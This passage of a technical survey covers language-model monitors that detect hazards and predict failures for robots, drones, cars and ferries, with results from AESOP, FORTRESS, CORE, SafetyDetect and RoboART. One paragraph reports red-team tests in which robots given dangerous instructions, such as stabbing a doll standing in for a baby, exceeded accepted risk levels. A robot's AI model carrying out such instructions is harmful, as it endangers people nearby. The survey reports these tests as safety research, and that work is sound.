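The method evaluates an action after it has happened, with a median delay of 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor. A car at 80 miles per hour travels about 1.7 kilometres in that time, so for now the method is suited to reviewing recorded drives.

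Step one could serve as a forecast, because it uses only video from before the decisive moment. A program could compare the required action with the path the car is planning and raise an alarm before the car follows that path. Adejumo and colleagues list this as untested. Such an alarm would need a more reliable step one, since most of the errors seem to arise there. When step one gave an acceptable action, step two was right in 180 of 181 clips. On the 72 clips used to choose a model, Qwen3.8-27B named exactly the right action in 31 and an acceptable one in 46.

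### Hazards in the home

Research on home robots mostly tests whether a model can recognise dangers to people. *Don’t forget to put the milk back!* (Mullen, Goyal and colleagues) introduces SafetyDetect, a set of 1,000 simulated home scenes with up to five hazards each. The hazards belong to 13 classes, such as a stove left on, spoiled food, or medicine within a child's reach.

The detector gives GPT-4 the simulator's list of where everything is instead of images. GPT-4 classifies each entry, such as "medication INSIDE livingroom ON floor", as normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children. It found 96.0% of the hazards this way, but only 12.4% when given just a list of objects, because whether a knife is dangerous depends on where it is. When asked to pick out the hazards from the list of relations instead of classifying every entry, it found at most 38.8%.

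The 96.0% detection rate is for perfect perception. In 20 trials with a real wheeled robot in a single room, where a program built the list from camera images, the rate was 89.1%. The program often missed spills, for example. GPT-4 also flagged odd arrangements in the simulated homes that the researchers hadn't planned, such as objects stacked to make a new piece of furniture. This made false alarms hard to count, so Mullen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, only their impression that there were few.

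Song, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Hazards in Daily Life?*, used language models to invent the hazards. Their system, AnomalyGen, gives several copies of a model roles such as homemaker or household safety adviser, and the copies build on each other's ideas over several rounds. Other programs turn the ideas into 3D scenes. GPT-4 then gets a text list of the objects and their positions that doesn't mention the intended hazard, and proposes a problem and a solution.

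Three students judged whether the proposals matched the intended hazard. The first proposal matched in 76% of the 111 scenes, and at least one of the first three matched in 82%. Everyday clutter caused most of the misses. Some proposals counted as misses were sensible, as when GPT-4 proposed throwing away a pill found on the floor and the expected answer was to put it on a table. Every scene contained a hazard, so this test gives no false-alarm rate either. GPT-4 also helped to invent the hazards it later had to find, so a hazard that never occurs to GPT-4 would be missing from both the scenes and its proposals.

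A hazard to people, such as a bottle of pills on the floor, may not affect the robot's task. Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, look for conditions that would make the robot's next step fail, so that it can change an outdated plan in time. For example, if the plan is to put a mug in the coffee machine and a cup is already there, the robot should first take out the cup.

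Before each step, the system builds a scene graph from a colour and depth image and compares it with stored graphs from earlier successful attempts at the same step. The similarity is the average of three scores, for matching objects, matching relations and the number of relations each object has.

Suppose the stored scene is a pot on a countertop, and now there is an apple on the pot. Two of the three objects match (0.67), as does one of the two relations (0.5). The third score, which compares the number of relations, is 0.75 if we take 2 as the largest possible difference. The average is 0.64, which is below the threshold of 0.85, so GPT-4o judges whether the step can go ahead. A loaf of bread on the countertop would also score 0.64, although it would not get in the robot's way. GPT-4o should approve that scene, and the system then stores it so that bread does not trigger more queries.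 But the system also stores any scene approved by mistake, and the robot would then skip the check in similar scenes.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated kitchen tasks designed to fail if the robot stuck to its plan. The robot completed 79% of them. A system that checked for failure after each step completed 67%, and one in which GPT-4o judged the raw image before each step completed 50%. A system that compared embeddings of whole images completed only 3%, probably because one misplaced object barely changes the embedding. Since every task contained a failure, the test doesn't measure how often the system would interrupt a task that was going well.

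One study classified 68 of the 100 robot failures in RoboFail, an existing dataset, as detectable before the robot acted, such as trying to start a microwave with its door open. The other 32, such as dropping an object, became visible only afterwards. This is a rare estimate of how many failures have a visible precursor, but people assembled the dataset, so its mix of failures may not match ordinary use.

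For 30 real failures of a robot arm, Yu and colleagues compared what two models could detect from raw images and from scene graphs.

| Model | Image | Scene graph | Image and object list | Scene graph and object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 83% | 73% | 80% |

Without an object list, both models did better with the scene graph, as newer models did in Chakraborty and colleagues' laboratory scenes. Here the graphs were made from the images, so the only information they added was the depth measurements. Giving GPT-4o a simple list of the objects closed nearly the whole gap, which suggests that its main trouble was recognising what was in the picture. The test had only 30 cases, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, and both models are now long out of date.

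### Newer models

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models understand physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based it on accounts of real injuries and on the operating limits of robots (*ASIMOV Benchmark v2*). In an example from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity and predict how a proposed action would change the risk. The benchmark also includes videos, and TensorFlow lists 287 and describes them as photorealistic.

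Models had more trouble with the limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), all the leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated such constraints at least 30% of the time when they had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. These models are from 2025, and current ones are probably better. Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor had the same weakness with the robot arm.

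In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that plans a robot's steps and hands the movements to another model. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety but gives no figures. Google also tells users there not to use the model in safety-critical work such as transportation, which rules out using it as a car's safety monitor.

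*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. The model can also detect spills and slips from live video, but this is detecting failures rather than predicting them. Tracking progress is closer to prediction, because a task that has stopped advancing may be about to fail. The model sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

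A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closest to testing failure prediction. Google DeepMind (2026) says the benchmark measures whether a model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is unsure.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor to the model that controls the robot's movements. According to Google's figures, reported in kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the share of tasks completed safely rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how many tasks still end unsafely.

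*Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, an article by Știrile ProTV, reports that Google's robot training covered people, babies, pets, fire and chemicals. It also describes earlier tests by Robocurve, in which robots received dangerous instructions, such as to stab a doll standing in for a baby. The robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. Blur is common in robot camera images, but most hazard benchmarks don't include it.

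### What generated and staged scenes can show

Generated scenes let researchers test dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. They can also show both a proper and an improper response to the same situation, which real recordings almost never do. This makes them good for comparing methods, as long as every method is tested on the same clips. They are much less reliable for estimating how often a monitor will be right on the road.

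One problem with artificial collections is that they contain clues unrelated to danger. Runwal and colleagues trained an ordinary image-based anomaly detector to separate undamaged roads from damaged ones, and it did so almost perfectly. But the two sets of images came from different collections, taken with different cameras in different countries, and the researchers conclude that the detector had learned to tell the collections apart. Adejumo and colleagues generated their clips of proper and improper driving separately, so the scenery may differ along with the car's behaviour.

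Variations on one scene can also make a test too easy. When Adejumo and colleagues trained their model further and tested it on new variants of scenes it had trained on, it reached 93.6% accuracy. When they held out whole groups of scenes, it reached 73.6%, which was lower than without the extra training. Thousands of generated clips of the same billboard in different weather provide little more evidence about a monitor than one clip of that billboard would.

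Adejumo and colleagues kept a generated clip only if the prompt, the motion measured in the video and a human reviewer's judgment of what the car did all matched. This is a sensible way to get correct labels, but it removes the ambiguous cases that a real monitor has to deal with.

In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025) tested a small wheeled robot with staged hazards in a workshop and a hallway. One model captioned the robot's camera images, and a language model classified the captions. They report correct results in 114 of 125 trials (91.2%), with delays of 2.5 to 25.2 seconds.

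The hazards were large printed pictures that filled most of the robot's view. A better monitor could have scored worse on this test by correctly recognizing that they were not real hazards.

Hazards are also far more common in artificial tests than in real driving. In the main test by Adejumo and colleagues, 47% of the clips showed an improper response, and 85% of the two-step monitor's alarms were right. If only one clip in a thousand showed an improper response, about 1 alarm in 156 would be right at the same detection and false-alarm rates. Estimating how many alarms would be right in practice requires long recordings of uneventful driving, which are easy to collect, but none of these tests used them.

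## Drone and legged-robot trials of warnings with a safe response

A warning helps only if it arrives while the robot can still reach a safe state. The lead time has to cover detecting the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the manoeuvre, so the longer a language model reasons, the less time remains for braking or turning. The driving monitor of Adejumo and colleagues took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, which is far too long for a moving car.

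A drone that flies at 2.5 metres per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 1.25 metres to stop. If it flies on for 3.1 seconds while a model reasons, it needs 9 metres, and with a delay of 18.9 seconds it needs about 48 metres. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a diagnosis takes may cause the collision the diagnosis is meant to prevent.

If a robot stopped at every alarm, every false alarm would interrupt its work, and a car on a highway can't safely stop just anywhere. AESOP, a 2024 system, keeps several fallbacks available while a model reasons. FORTRESS, from 2025, does most of the reasoning before any alarm.

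### A fast check and a slow judgement

In AESOP, Sinha and colleagues divide the monitoring between two language models. A small one turns each scene description into an embedding and scores the embedding by its distance from those of stored normal scenes. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 95% of the scores the stored scenes get when compared with each other. The alarm starts a larger model, which writes out its reasoning and decides whether the anomaly matters.

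The small model is fast because it computes an embedding in one pass through the network, while a model that writes an answer needs a pass for every token (a word or word fragment). On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, the object detector took 0.025 seconds and the embedding 0.028 seconds, which allows about 19 checks a second. GPT-4, queried over the internet and writing out its reasoning, took 18.88 seconds on average, about 350 times as long as one check.

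Sinha and colleagues first tested the fast check on written scenes for a warehouse robot, a self-driving taxi and an air taxi. Accuracy depended more on how many kinds of normal object and combination the store covered than on the sheer number of scenes. With enough kinds covered, the best small models beat GPT-4. These are the results for the air taxi, the hardest of the three, with 80% of the normal scenes in the store:

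| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings from MPNet (110 million weights) | 93% |
| Embeddings from Mistral (7 billion weights) | 94% |
| Embeddings from OpenAI's Ada 002 | 85% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 75% |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 86% |

GPT-4 was at a disadvantage here because it was given none of the stored scenes. The researchers counted a flying bird as normal and a swarming flock as an anomaly, and GPT-4 had to guess where they had drawn that line. They argued that the stored scenes would not fit into GPT-4's limited input. Current models accept much longer inputs, so a fairer comparison might now give a different result.

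The small model also did much worse on more complicated scenes. In the simulated stop-sign and traffic-light scenes, with corrected descriptions and a 5% false-alarm rate, MPNet caught 69% of the anomalies and Mistral caught 95%. Mistral took 0.32 seconds per embedding, so it could run only about three checks a second. AESOP therefore reached its speed of about 20 checks a second and its best accuracy on driving scenes with different models.

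The store also has to match the places where the robot works. When Sinha and colleagues left out the normal scenes from every route that contained an anomaly, Mistral's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19%. The rate rose from 5% to 57% for a detector that embedded the camera images directly, probably because that detector reacted to new scenery as well as new meaning.

For the slow stage, the researchers used only anomalies from the air-taxi scenes. Some were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path, and others were dangerous, such as a fighter jet. The model had to choose between continuing and using a fallback.

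| Model | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct answer | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, written reasoning | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

Written reasoning made both models more accurate, but it takes the most time. The robot also fails to respond if either stage misses the danger. If the fast check catches 95% of dangerous scenes and the slow model recognises 89% of those, the robot responds to about 85% of all dangerous scenes.

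### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

AESOP's controller uses model predictive control. At every step it plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first command and then plans again. AESOP computes several plans at once. Plan 0 leads to the robot's goal, and each other plan i leads to a recovery region, such as an alternative landing site. In slightly simplified notation, the controller minimises

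$$C(x^0, u^0)$$

subject to

$$x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k), \qquad x^i_k \in \mathcal{X}, \qquad u^i_k \in \mathcal{U} \qquad \text{for every plan } i$$

$$x^i_{T+1} \in \mathcal{X}^i_R \qquad \text{for every fallback } i$$

$$u^i_0 = u^0_0 \qquad \text{for every fallback } i$$

$$u^i_k = u^j_k \qquad \text{for all fallbacks } i, j \text{ and } k \le K$$

Here x is the robot's state (its position, speed and so on), u is a command, and k counts time steps from the present, when all plans start. The model of the robot's motion is f, and C is the plan's cost, such as the remaining distance to the goal. The sets 𝒳 and 𝒰 contain the allowed states and commands.

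The second line requires each fallback plan to end inside its own recovery region within the planning horizon of T steps. The third line makes all plans begin with the same command, so the robot can take one more step towards its goal without losing any fallback. The last line makes the fallback plans identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the slow model may take. After an alarm, the robot follows these shared steps while the model runs, and the plans diverge only when the answer is due.

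For example, suppose a drone has a top speed of 2 metres per second and must land within 4 seconds. One landing site is 3 metres behind it and another is 6 metres ahead. If the slow model takes 1.5 seconds, the drone has 2.5 seconds left when the answer arrives, enough to cover 5 metres. To keep both sites available, it must then be between 1 and 2 metres ahead of its present position. At full speed it would be 3 metres ahead, and the site behind it would be out of reach. The controller therefore slows the drone down, although no rule tells it to slow down after an alarm. (The example ignores the time a drone needs to change speed.)

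Sinha and colleagues prove a theorem about this controller. If the planning problem has a solution for some set of fallbacks at the start, then:

- the robot's states and commands always stay within their limits;
- at least one fallback is reachable at every moment;
- if the slow model chooses a fallback, the robot is in that recovery region at most T + 1 steps after the alarm and stays there.

The proof shows that a valid plan at one step always yields a valid plan at the next. Before an alarm, the controller can drop the first command of each fallback plan, which the robot has just carried out, and add a command at the end that keeps the robot inside the recovery region. After an alarm, the planning horizon shrinks by one at each step, so the rest of the old plan remains valid without a new command.

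The theorem assumes that the motion model is exact, that the slow model answers within K steps, and that the robot can remain in a recovery region indefinitely, as a drone can after landing. It doesn't guarantee that the fast check will detect the anomaly, that the slow model's choice will be good, or that more than one fallback will be reachable. The only reachable fallback might be unsafe, such as a car park full of people.

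### AESOP in flight

To measure the effect of the delay, Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. The drone could land in either of two fields, on a roof or in a car park. They compared AESOP with a planner that looked for a route to the chosen site only after the answer arrived, and with one that kept fallbacks reachable but assumed an immediate answer.

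| Planner | Reached the chosen landing site |
|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps fallbacks reachable, ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The theorem largely guarantees AESOP's 100%, so the more informative result is how badly the other two did with a delay of only 1.5 seconds. With the planner that ignored the delay, the drone had a safe landing site in reach when the alarm came. But it kept flying towards its goal while the model reasoned, and the site was often out of reach by the time the model chose it.

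The 1.5-second delay came from an earlier paper on drones. Sinha and colleagues measured longer delays, averaging 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.88 seconds for GPT-4. AESOP could not have used GPT-4 with the simulation's 4-second planning horizon, because K has to be shorter than the horizon. A longer horizon would allow it, but the drone would have to stay close to its landing sites for about 20 seconds after each alarm.

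The real drone therefore used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had reached 77% accuracy in the slow-stage test, instead of GPT-4, which had reached 90%. The researchers chose K by sending the model 500 queries and finding that 95% of the answers arrived within 4.3 seconds. At that rate, about one answer in 20 would be late and the theorem wouldn't cover it, but no answers were late in the flights.

The drone's task was to land on a red box in a room cluttered with objects such as a bicycle tyre and a drill. Its fallbacks were a blue box and a zone where it could hover. Sinha and colleagues had first flown it over the clutter to record normal scenes, which included drones on the ground. They staged these situations:

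- With the red box free, the drone landed there and ignored the clutter.
- With another drone on the red box, it pulled back and then landed on the blue one.
- With drones on both boxes, it went to the hovering zone.
- With a keyboard on the floor, which the stored scenes didn't include, it slowed down until the language model judged the keyboard harmless, and then landed on the red box.

Together, the flights show each part of the system working on real hardware. But Sinha and colleagues give no success rates for them, and the drone flew at no more than 1 metre per second in a room where cameras tracked its position. The researchers also decided beforehand which anomalies were dangerous, so the flights don't measure how often an alarm would correctly predict a failure in ordinary use.

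### FORTRESS: reasoning before the alarm

AESOP's engineers marked the recovery regions by hand, and its planner can't detect whether the route to them passes a hazard such as a burning roof. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which finds landing places and dangerous areas itself. A separate monitor raises the alarm, and FORTRESS prepares the response.

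The slow computations run during normal operation. Engineers describe a kind of fallback location in words, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and the vision-language model Molmo points to matching places in the camera image. A program converts these points into positions using depth measurements and stores the positions. A reasoning model receives a description of the surroundings and lists the kinds of failure the robot may meet there, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". Ganai and colleagues argue that dangerous scenes vary endlessly in detail, but most belong to a limited number of kinds.

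An embedding model then measures how close a description ω comes to a kind of failure φ. The distance d(ω, φ) is 1 minus the cosine between their embeddings, so it is small when the two have similar meanings. FORTRESS computes this distance for descriptions of scenes that the robot is known to handle and sets a threshold Δ for each kind of failure, so that only a small share of the safe descriptions come closer than Δ. For any place x, an object detector lists what is nearby, and the danger score is

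$$\theta_\varphi(x) = \Delta_\varphi - d(\omega_x, \varphi)$$

where ω with subscript x is the description of what the detector found there. The place counts as unsafe if the score is positive for any kind of failure.

Ganai and colleagues tested this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The safe descriptions included people and ladders, but never a person on a ladder. The system classified "person" and "ladder" as safe and "person on a ladder" as dangerous. To illustrate with invented distances, suppose "person" lies 0.50 from the failure "Worker Injury", "ladder" lies 0.46 from it, and the threshold is 0.42. Both are safe because their distances exceed the threshold. If "person on a ladder" lies at 0.35, its danger score is 0.07 and the robot should keep away, since it could knock the person down. A detector of unusual scenes might also have raised an alarm, but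 it couldn't have linked the scene to a particular danger.

Each kind of failure on the list adds its own false alarms, so longer lists could hurt performance. Ganai and colleagues therefore tested lists of 1 to 50 kinds on written descriptions of drone scenes. Performance generally improved as the lists grew and then levelled off. With OpenAI's embedding model, the probability of ranking an unsafe description as more dangerous than a safe one was consistently above 0.95.

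After an alarm, a planner looks for a path τ to one of the stored places, choosing the path whose worst moment is least dangerous:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \; \max_{h} \; \max_{x \in \tau} \; \theta_h(x)$$

The index h runs over all the listed kinds of failure and ordinary collisions. If even the best path has a positive score somewhere, the planner tries another place or another kind of fallback. It builds paths out of short straight steps, and a step can cut across the edge of a danger zone even if both its ends lie outside. Ganai and colleagues prove how short the steps must be to prevent this. Suppose the drone must stay 10 centimetres from an obstacle and may stray up to 5 centimetres from its path. The whole path must then stay 15 centimetres from the obstacle. If the planner keeps the ends of each step 16 centimetres away, then by Pythagoras half a step can be at most √(16² − 15²)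 ≈ 5.6 centimetres, so a full step can be at most about 11 centimetres. The real drone's planner used steps of 10 centimetres.

### How well FORTRESS recognised danger

For the room under construction, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed about ten kinds of failure from one picture. The unsafe scenes included cables, caution tape and a chemical spill. Ganai and colleagues compared FORTRESS with models that judged whether each description was safe when they received it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns.

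| Method | Unsafe descriptions caught | Safe descriptions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, asked on the spot | 89% | 40% | 64% |
| o3-mini, asked on the spot | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked on the spot | 100% | 70% | 85% |

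The best version of FORTRESS had a false-alarm rate of 2%, compared with 20% for o3-mini and 30% for o4-mini. But it missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions, while o3-mini missed 5% and o4-mini none. Which is better depends on how harmful a miss would be. FORTRESS's clear advantage is speed. Its check took 0.011 seconds, compared with 3.23 seconds for o3-mini and 2.68 for o4-mini.

FORTRESS's lead in accuracy is also less certain because the best embedding model varies with the setting. Qwen2 was the best for the legged robot but the worst of these three on written scenes for boats and self-driving cars, so an engineer would need labelled unsafe scenes from the robot's own surroundings to choose between them. The test measured only how well the method classified descriptions of what the robot encountered, not whether the robot then walked a safe route.

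Ganai and colleagues tested FORTRESS's planning with a simulated drone that had to land on city roofs, some occupied by people, fire engines or traffic cones. FORTRESS found a safe plan more than 90% of the time, and failed only when every roof was occupied by something unsafe. They also adapted AESOP to find landing places in the same way, but it planned paths close to fire engines and rooftop parties. Another planner kept 4 metres away from every detected object, harmless or not, and often found no path.

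They also flew a real drone over a model city, where one roof was on fire, one was under construction, one held parked vehicles, one was empty and one had a garden. The drone landed on the garden roof. Finding the landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing the failures took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, but both steps ran before the alarm. After the alarm, only the 0.011-second check and the planner had to run, and the planner took 1.28 seconds on average.

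A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second would still cover about 3 metres during that delay. Ganai and colleagues' proof covers errors in following the path but not the time spent finding it, so a fast drone would also need something like AESOP's shared stretch. Another weakness of preparing in advance is that the list of failures is based on the information the model had before the alarm, so a danger that resembles nothing on the list is classed as safe.

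### Writing safety rules on the move

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, instead present CORE, a system in which a vision-language model writes new rules throughout the robot's journey. The model needs only general guidance, such as respecting pedestrians' social norms. If the camera image shows a wet-floor sign, the model can write a rule that the area around the sign is unsafe. Another network locates the sign in the image, and the system uses depth measurements to mark the unsafe area on a grid of the floor. Each cell's estimated safety is the share of sightings in which it counted as safe, so a cell with 18 safe sightings and 2 unsafe ones gets 0.9.

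A control barrier function then keeps the robot inside the safe area by lowering its maximum approach speed as it nears the boundary. If the limit is half the remaining distance per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and one 0.4 metres away at up to 0.2. Within that limit, the controller changes the planned movement as little as possible. In simulation and on real robots, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods without such reasoning.

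This design needs no alarm, but delay still matters. The guarantee assumes that an update never suddenly marks the robot's current position as unsafe, so the model has to recognise a danger before the robot enters it. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second and the delay is 3 seconds, the model must recognise a wet-floor sign at least 3 metres before the unsafe area begins.

### When the answer comes late

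AESOP needs an upper limit on the slow model's response time, but its researchers didn't specify what the robot should do if the model exceeds that limit. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a default response for a small self-driving ferry. After an alarm, a program marks the camera image with up to 15 numbered paths over open water, and a vision-language model chooses one or tells the boat to hold its position. If the model answers too late or in the wrong format, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator, who can take over with a joystick at any time.

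They tested the models on 40 harbour scenes with divers' flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. One test scored, from 0 to 1, how well a model described the danger and a sensible response. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 in 59 seconds. Taking ten times as long therefore improved the score very little, although GPT-5 itself did the marking.

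Choosing a path was harder. The best model, GPT-5 at a low setting, chose a path that human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes and took 16 seconds. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the rightmost path in 50%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. In the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, but gained no distance in the first ten seconds.

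The team then ran the system five times on the real ferry with a diver's flag in the water. The model took about 30 seconds, and the researchers triggered the alarms by hand. That delay is acceptable for a boat starting from rest in a sheltered harbour, which would cover only about 15 metres in that time at the system's cautious speed of 1 knot. The fallback also has to last until a person takes over, which studies of inland vessels suggest can take more than 20 seconds.

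Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, removes the need for a limit on the response time by having the robot brake at a deadline tracked by its own clock. For each moment up to 10 seconds ahead, a program predicts what would happen if the robot followed its current plan until then and braked. The program adds conformal safety margins around the robot's path and the predicted paths of pedestrians. The deadline is the latest moment when braking would still keep the robot clear of walls and people. If no checked new plan is ready by then, the robot stops.

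Iqbal tested this in 81,000 simulated missions in a building, where a small language model, Qwen3-4B, had to interpret signs about closed corridors or delivery requests. When the model answered immediately, it made a wrong decision in 25% of the sign missions and 37% of the delivery missions. Full reasoning lowered these rates to 1% and 2%. No collisions occurred while the robot was moving. In one setting, following the plan until the deadline cut late arrivals by 64% compared with stopping as soon as the model began to reason.

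But pedestrians walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the main simulated missions, and in 32% of those where the model ran live on a Jetson AGX Orin. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, as most real ones would, so the real-world rate is probably much lower. Still, the result shows that stopping isn't always a safe fallback. The live answers took 26 to 93 seconds on average and the deadline was at most 10 seconds away, so the robot probably stood in people's way for most of the time the model was reasoning.

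*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks in which the robot first stops, then backs up to its last safe position, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. It also recommends that researchers report how often robots use each fallback alongside the number of collisions, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use. A measure like this would have distinguished AESOP from a drone that hovers at every alarm.

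### How far the delay has shrunk

Since 2024, short answers have become much faster, but answers with long reasoning have not. Times in the table are averages unless shown as a range. They are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ.

| Study | Model | Where it ran | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, written reasoning | Cloud | 18.9 s |
| Sinha and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, written reasoning | Cloud | 3.1 s |
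| Ganai and colleagues, 2025 | o4-mini, yes or no | Cloud | 2.7 s |
| Christensen and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5, highest setting | Cloud | 59 s |
| Runwal and colleagues, 2026 | Cosmos-Reason1-7B, very short answer | Desktop graphics card | 0.5 s |
| Iqbal, 2026 | Qwen3-4B, limited reasoning | Jetson AGX Orin | 26–93 s |

Much of the gain comes from producing each token faster. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports that better software cut the time per token from 0.227 to 0.032 seconds for a model with 2 billion weights running on a drone's own computer. A 100-token answer would then take about 3 seconds instead of 23, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning would still take 32 seconds.

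A robot can avoid needing an internet connection by running a smaller model on board, but this doesn't always save time. *Fly0* (2026) reports real flights in which a cloud model with 32 billion weights updated the drone's understanding of the scene every one to two seconds, while an onboard model with 7 billion weights did so every three seconds. The drone completed 62.9% of its tasks with the cloud model and 57.8% with the onboard one. If the connection fails, the drone can hover or fly home.

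A model's response speed matters less when a simple controller can keep the robot safe while it waits. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) tested this with simulated drones whose cameras gave poor images. A hand-written controller kept the drone stable while a vision-language model advised it on where to go. Because the advice could be outdated when it arrived, the drone flew back to where it had taken the picture before turning. Llama 3.2 Vision, the model with the soundest reasoning, gave the best results. This approach works for a drone that can hover and retrace its path, but a car at 80 miles per hour travels 18 metres while waiting half a second for an answer and can't go back.

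## Forecasts of failure under changed conditions, checked on real robots

A runtime monitor has only seconds to act because the robot is already in the risky condition. Engineers also want to know which conditions will make a robot fail before they deploy it, so that they can keep it out of those conditions, use a different policy or train it further. Testing every condition on the real robot is slow, because measuring one success rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 attempts. Testing 12 conditions therefore takes more than a thousand. Some tests, such as those with a person's hand near the gripper, are also dangerous.

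Several research groups now forecast a robot's success rate under a given condition, such as 10% on a higher table, without running the robot. These forecasts don't identify which attempts will fail.

### Editing the camera image

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method that starts with camera images from the beginning of normal attempts. Imagen 3, a generative image editor, edits these images to follow a written instruction, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the mat without hiding any objects. Imagen 3 makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or discards all four if none matches the instruction. To imitate a change in table height, the researchers zoomed in on the table in the image.

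RoboART then measures how unusual each edited image is for the particular policy. Its score works like the embedding score of Sinha and colleagues, but it uses the policy's own embeddings and averages the distances to the k closest normal images instead of using only the closest. Because the embeddings come from the policy, a change it ignores should add little to the distance, even if a person would find it striking.

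Majumdar and colleagues use conformal calibration to set the alarm threshold so that the share of normal images above it matches the policy's normal failure rate. The usual target is a low false-alarm rate. For example, if a policy succeeds in 65% of normal attempts, the threshold is set so that about 35 of 100 normal images exceed it. If 90 of 100 images edited to show a higher table exceed it, the forecast success rate for the higher table is 100 − 90 = 10%. If 40 of 100 images with a trash can exceed it, the forecast success rate for the trash can is 60%.

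### The check on a real robot

The test robot grasped objects from a table with one arm. Majumdar and colleagues trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and a pink mat. Both were diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. One of them, a hybrid, could also choose a single point to reach and let a conventional planner work out the path. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 attempts under normal conditions.

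The 12 changed conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, two trash cans, a laptop, a candle, a person close to the table and a different table height. The researchers ran each policy at least 20 times in each condition, for more than 500 real attempts.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between forecast and real success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
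| Average gap between forecast and real success | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the forecasts put the conditions in exactly the right order, and 0 means their order is unrelated to the measured one. The average gap of 0.10 is about as small as this test could show. If the true success rate is 50%, a measurement from 20 attempts misses it by about 9 percentage points on average, so even a perfect forecast would look off by about that much. Majumdar and colleagues say the gap of 0.19 is also roughly within the noise, but it is about twice what noise alone would produce on average.

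They also don't compare RoboART with a simple guess, such as forecasting the same success rate for every condition, so it is hard to say how much its forecasts of absolute success add to such a guess. The rankings are better evidence, because a constant guess can't produce a ranking.

Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. This was surprising because the training data included objects in many positions on the table but no one standing that close. RoboART correctly forecast that the table height would do much more harm. A language model that judges scenes by human intuition, like the one Elhafsi and colleagues tested on a robot arm, would probably have flagged the person instead.

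The weakness may be common. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) found that policies trained with varied visuals generalised poorly to changed table heights, but reasonably well to other visual changes.

### Retraining on the worst conditions

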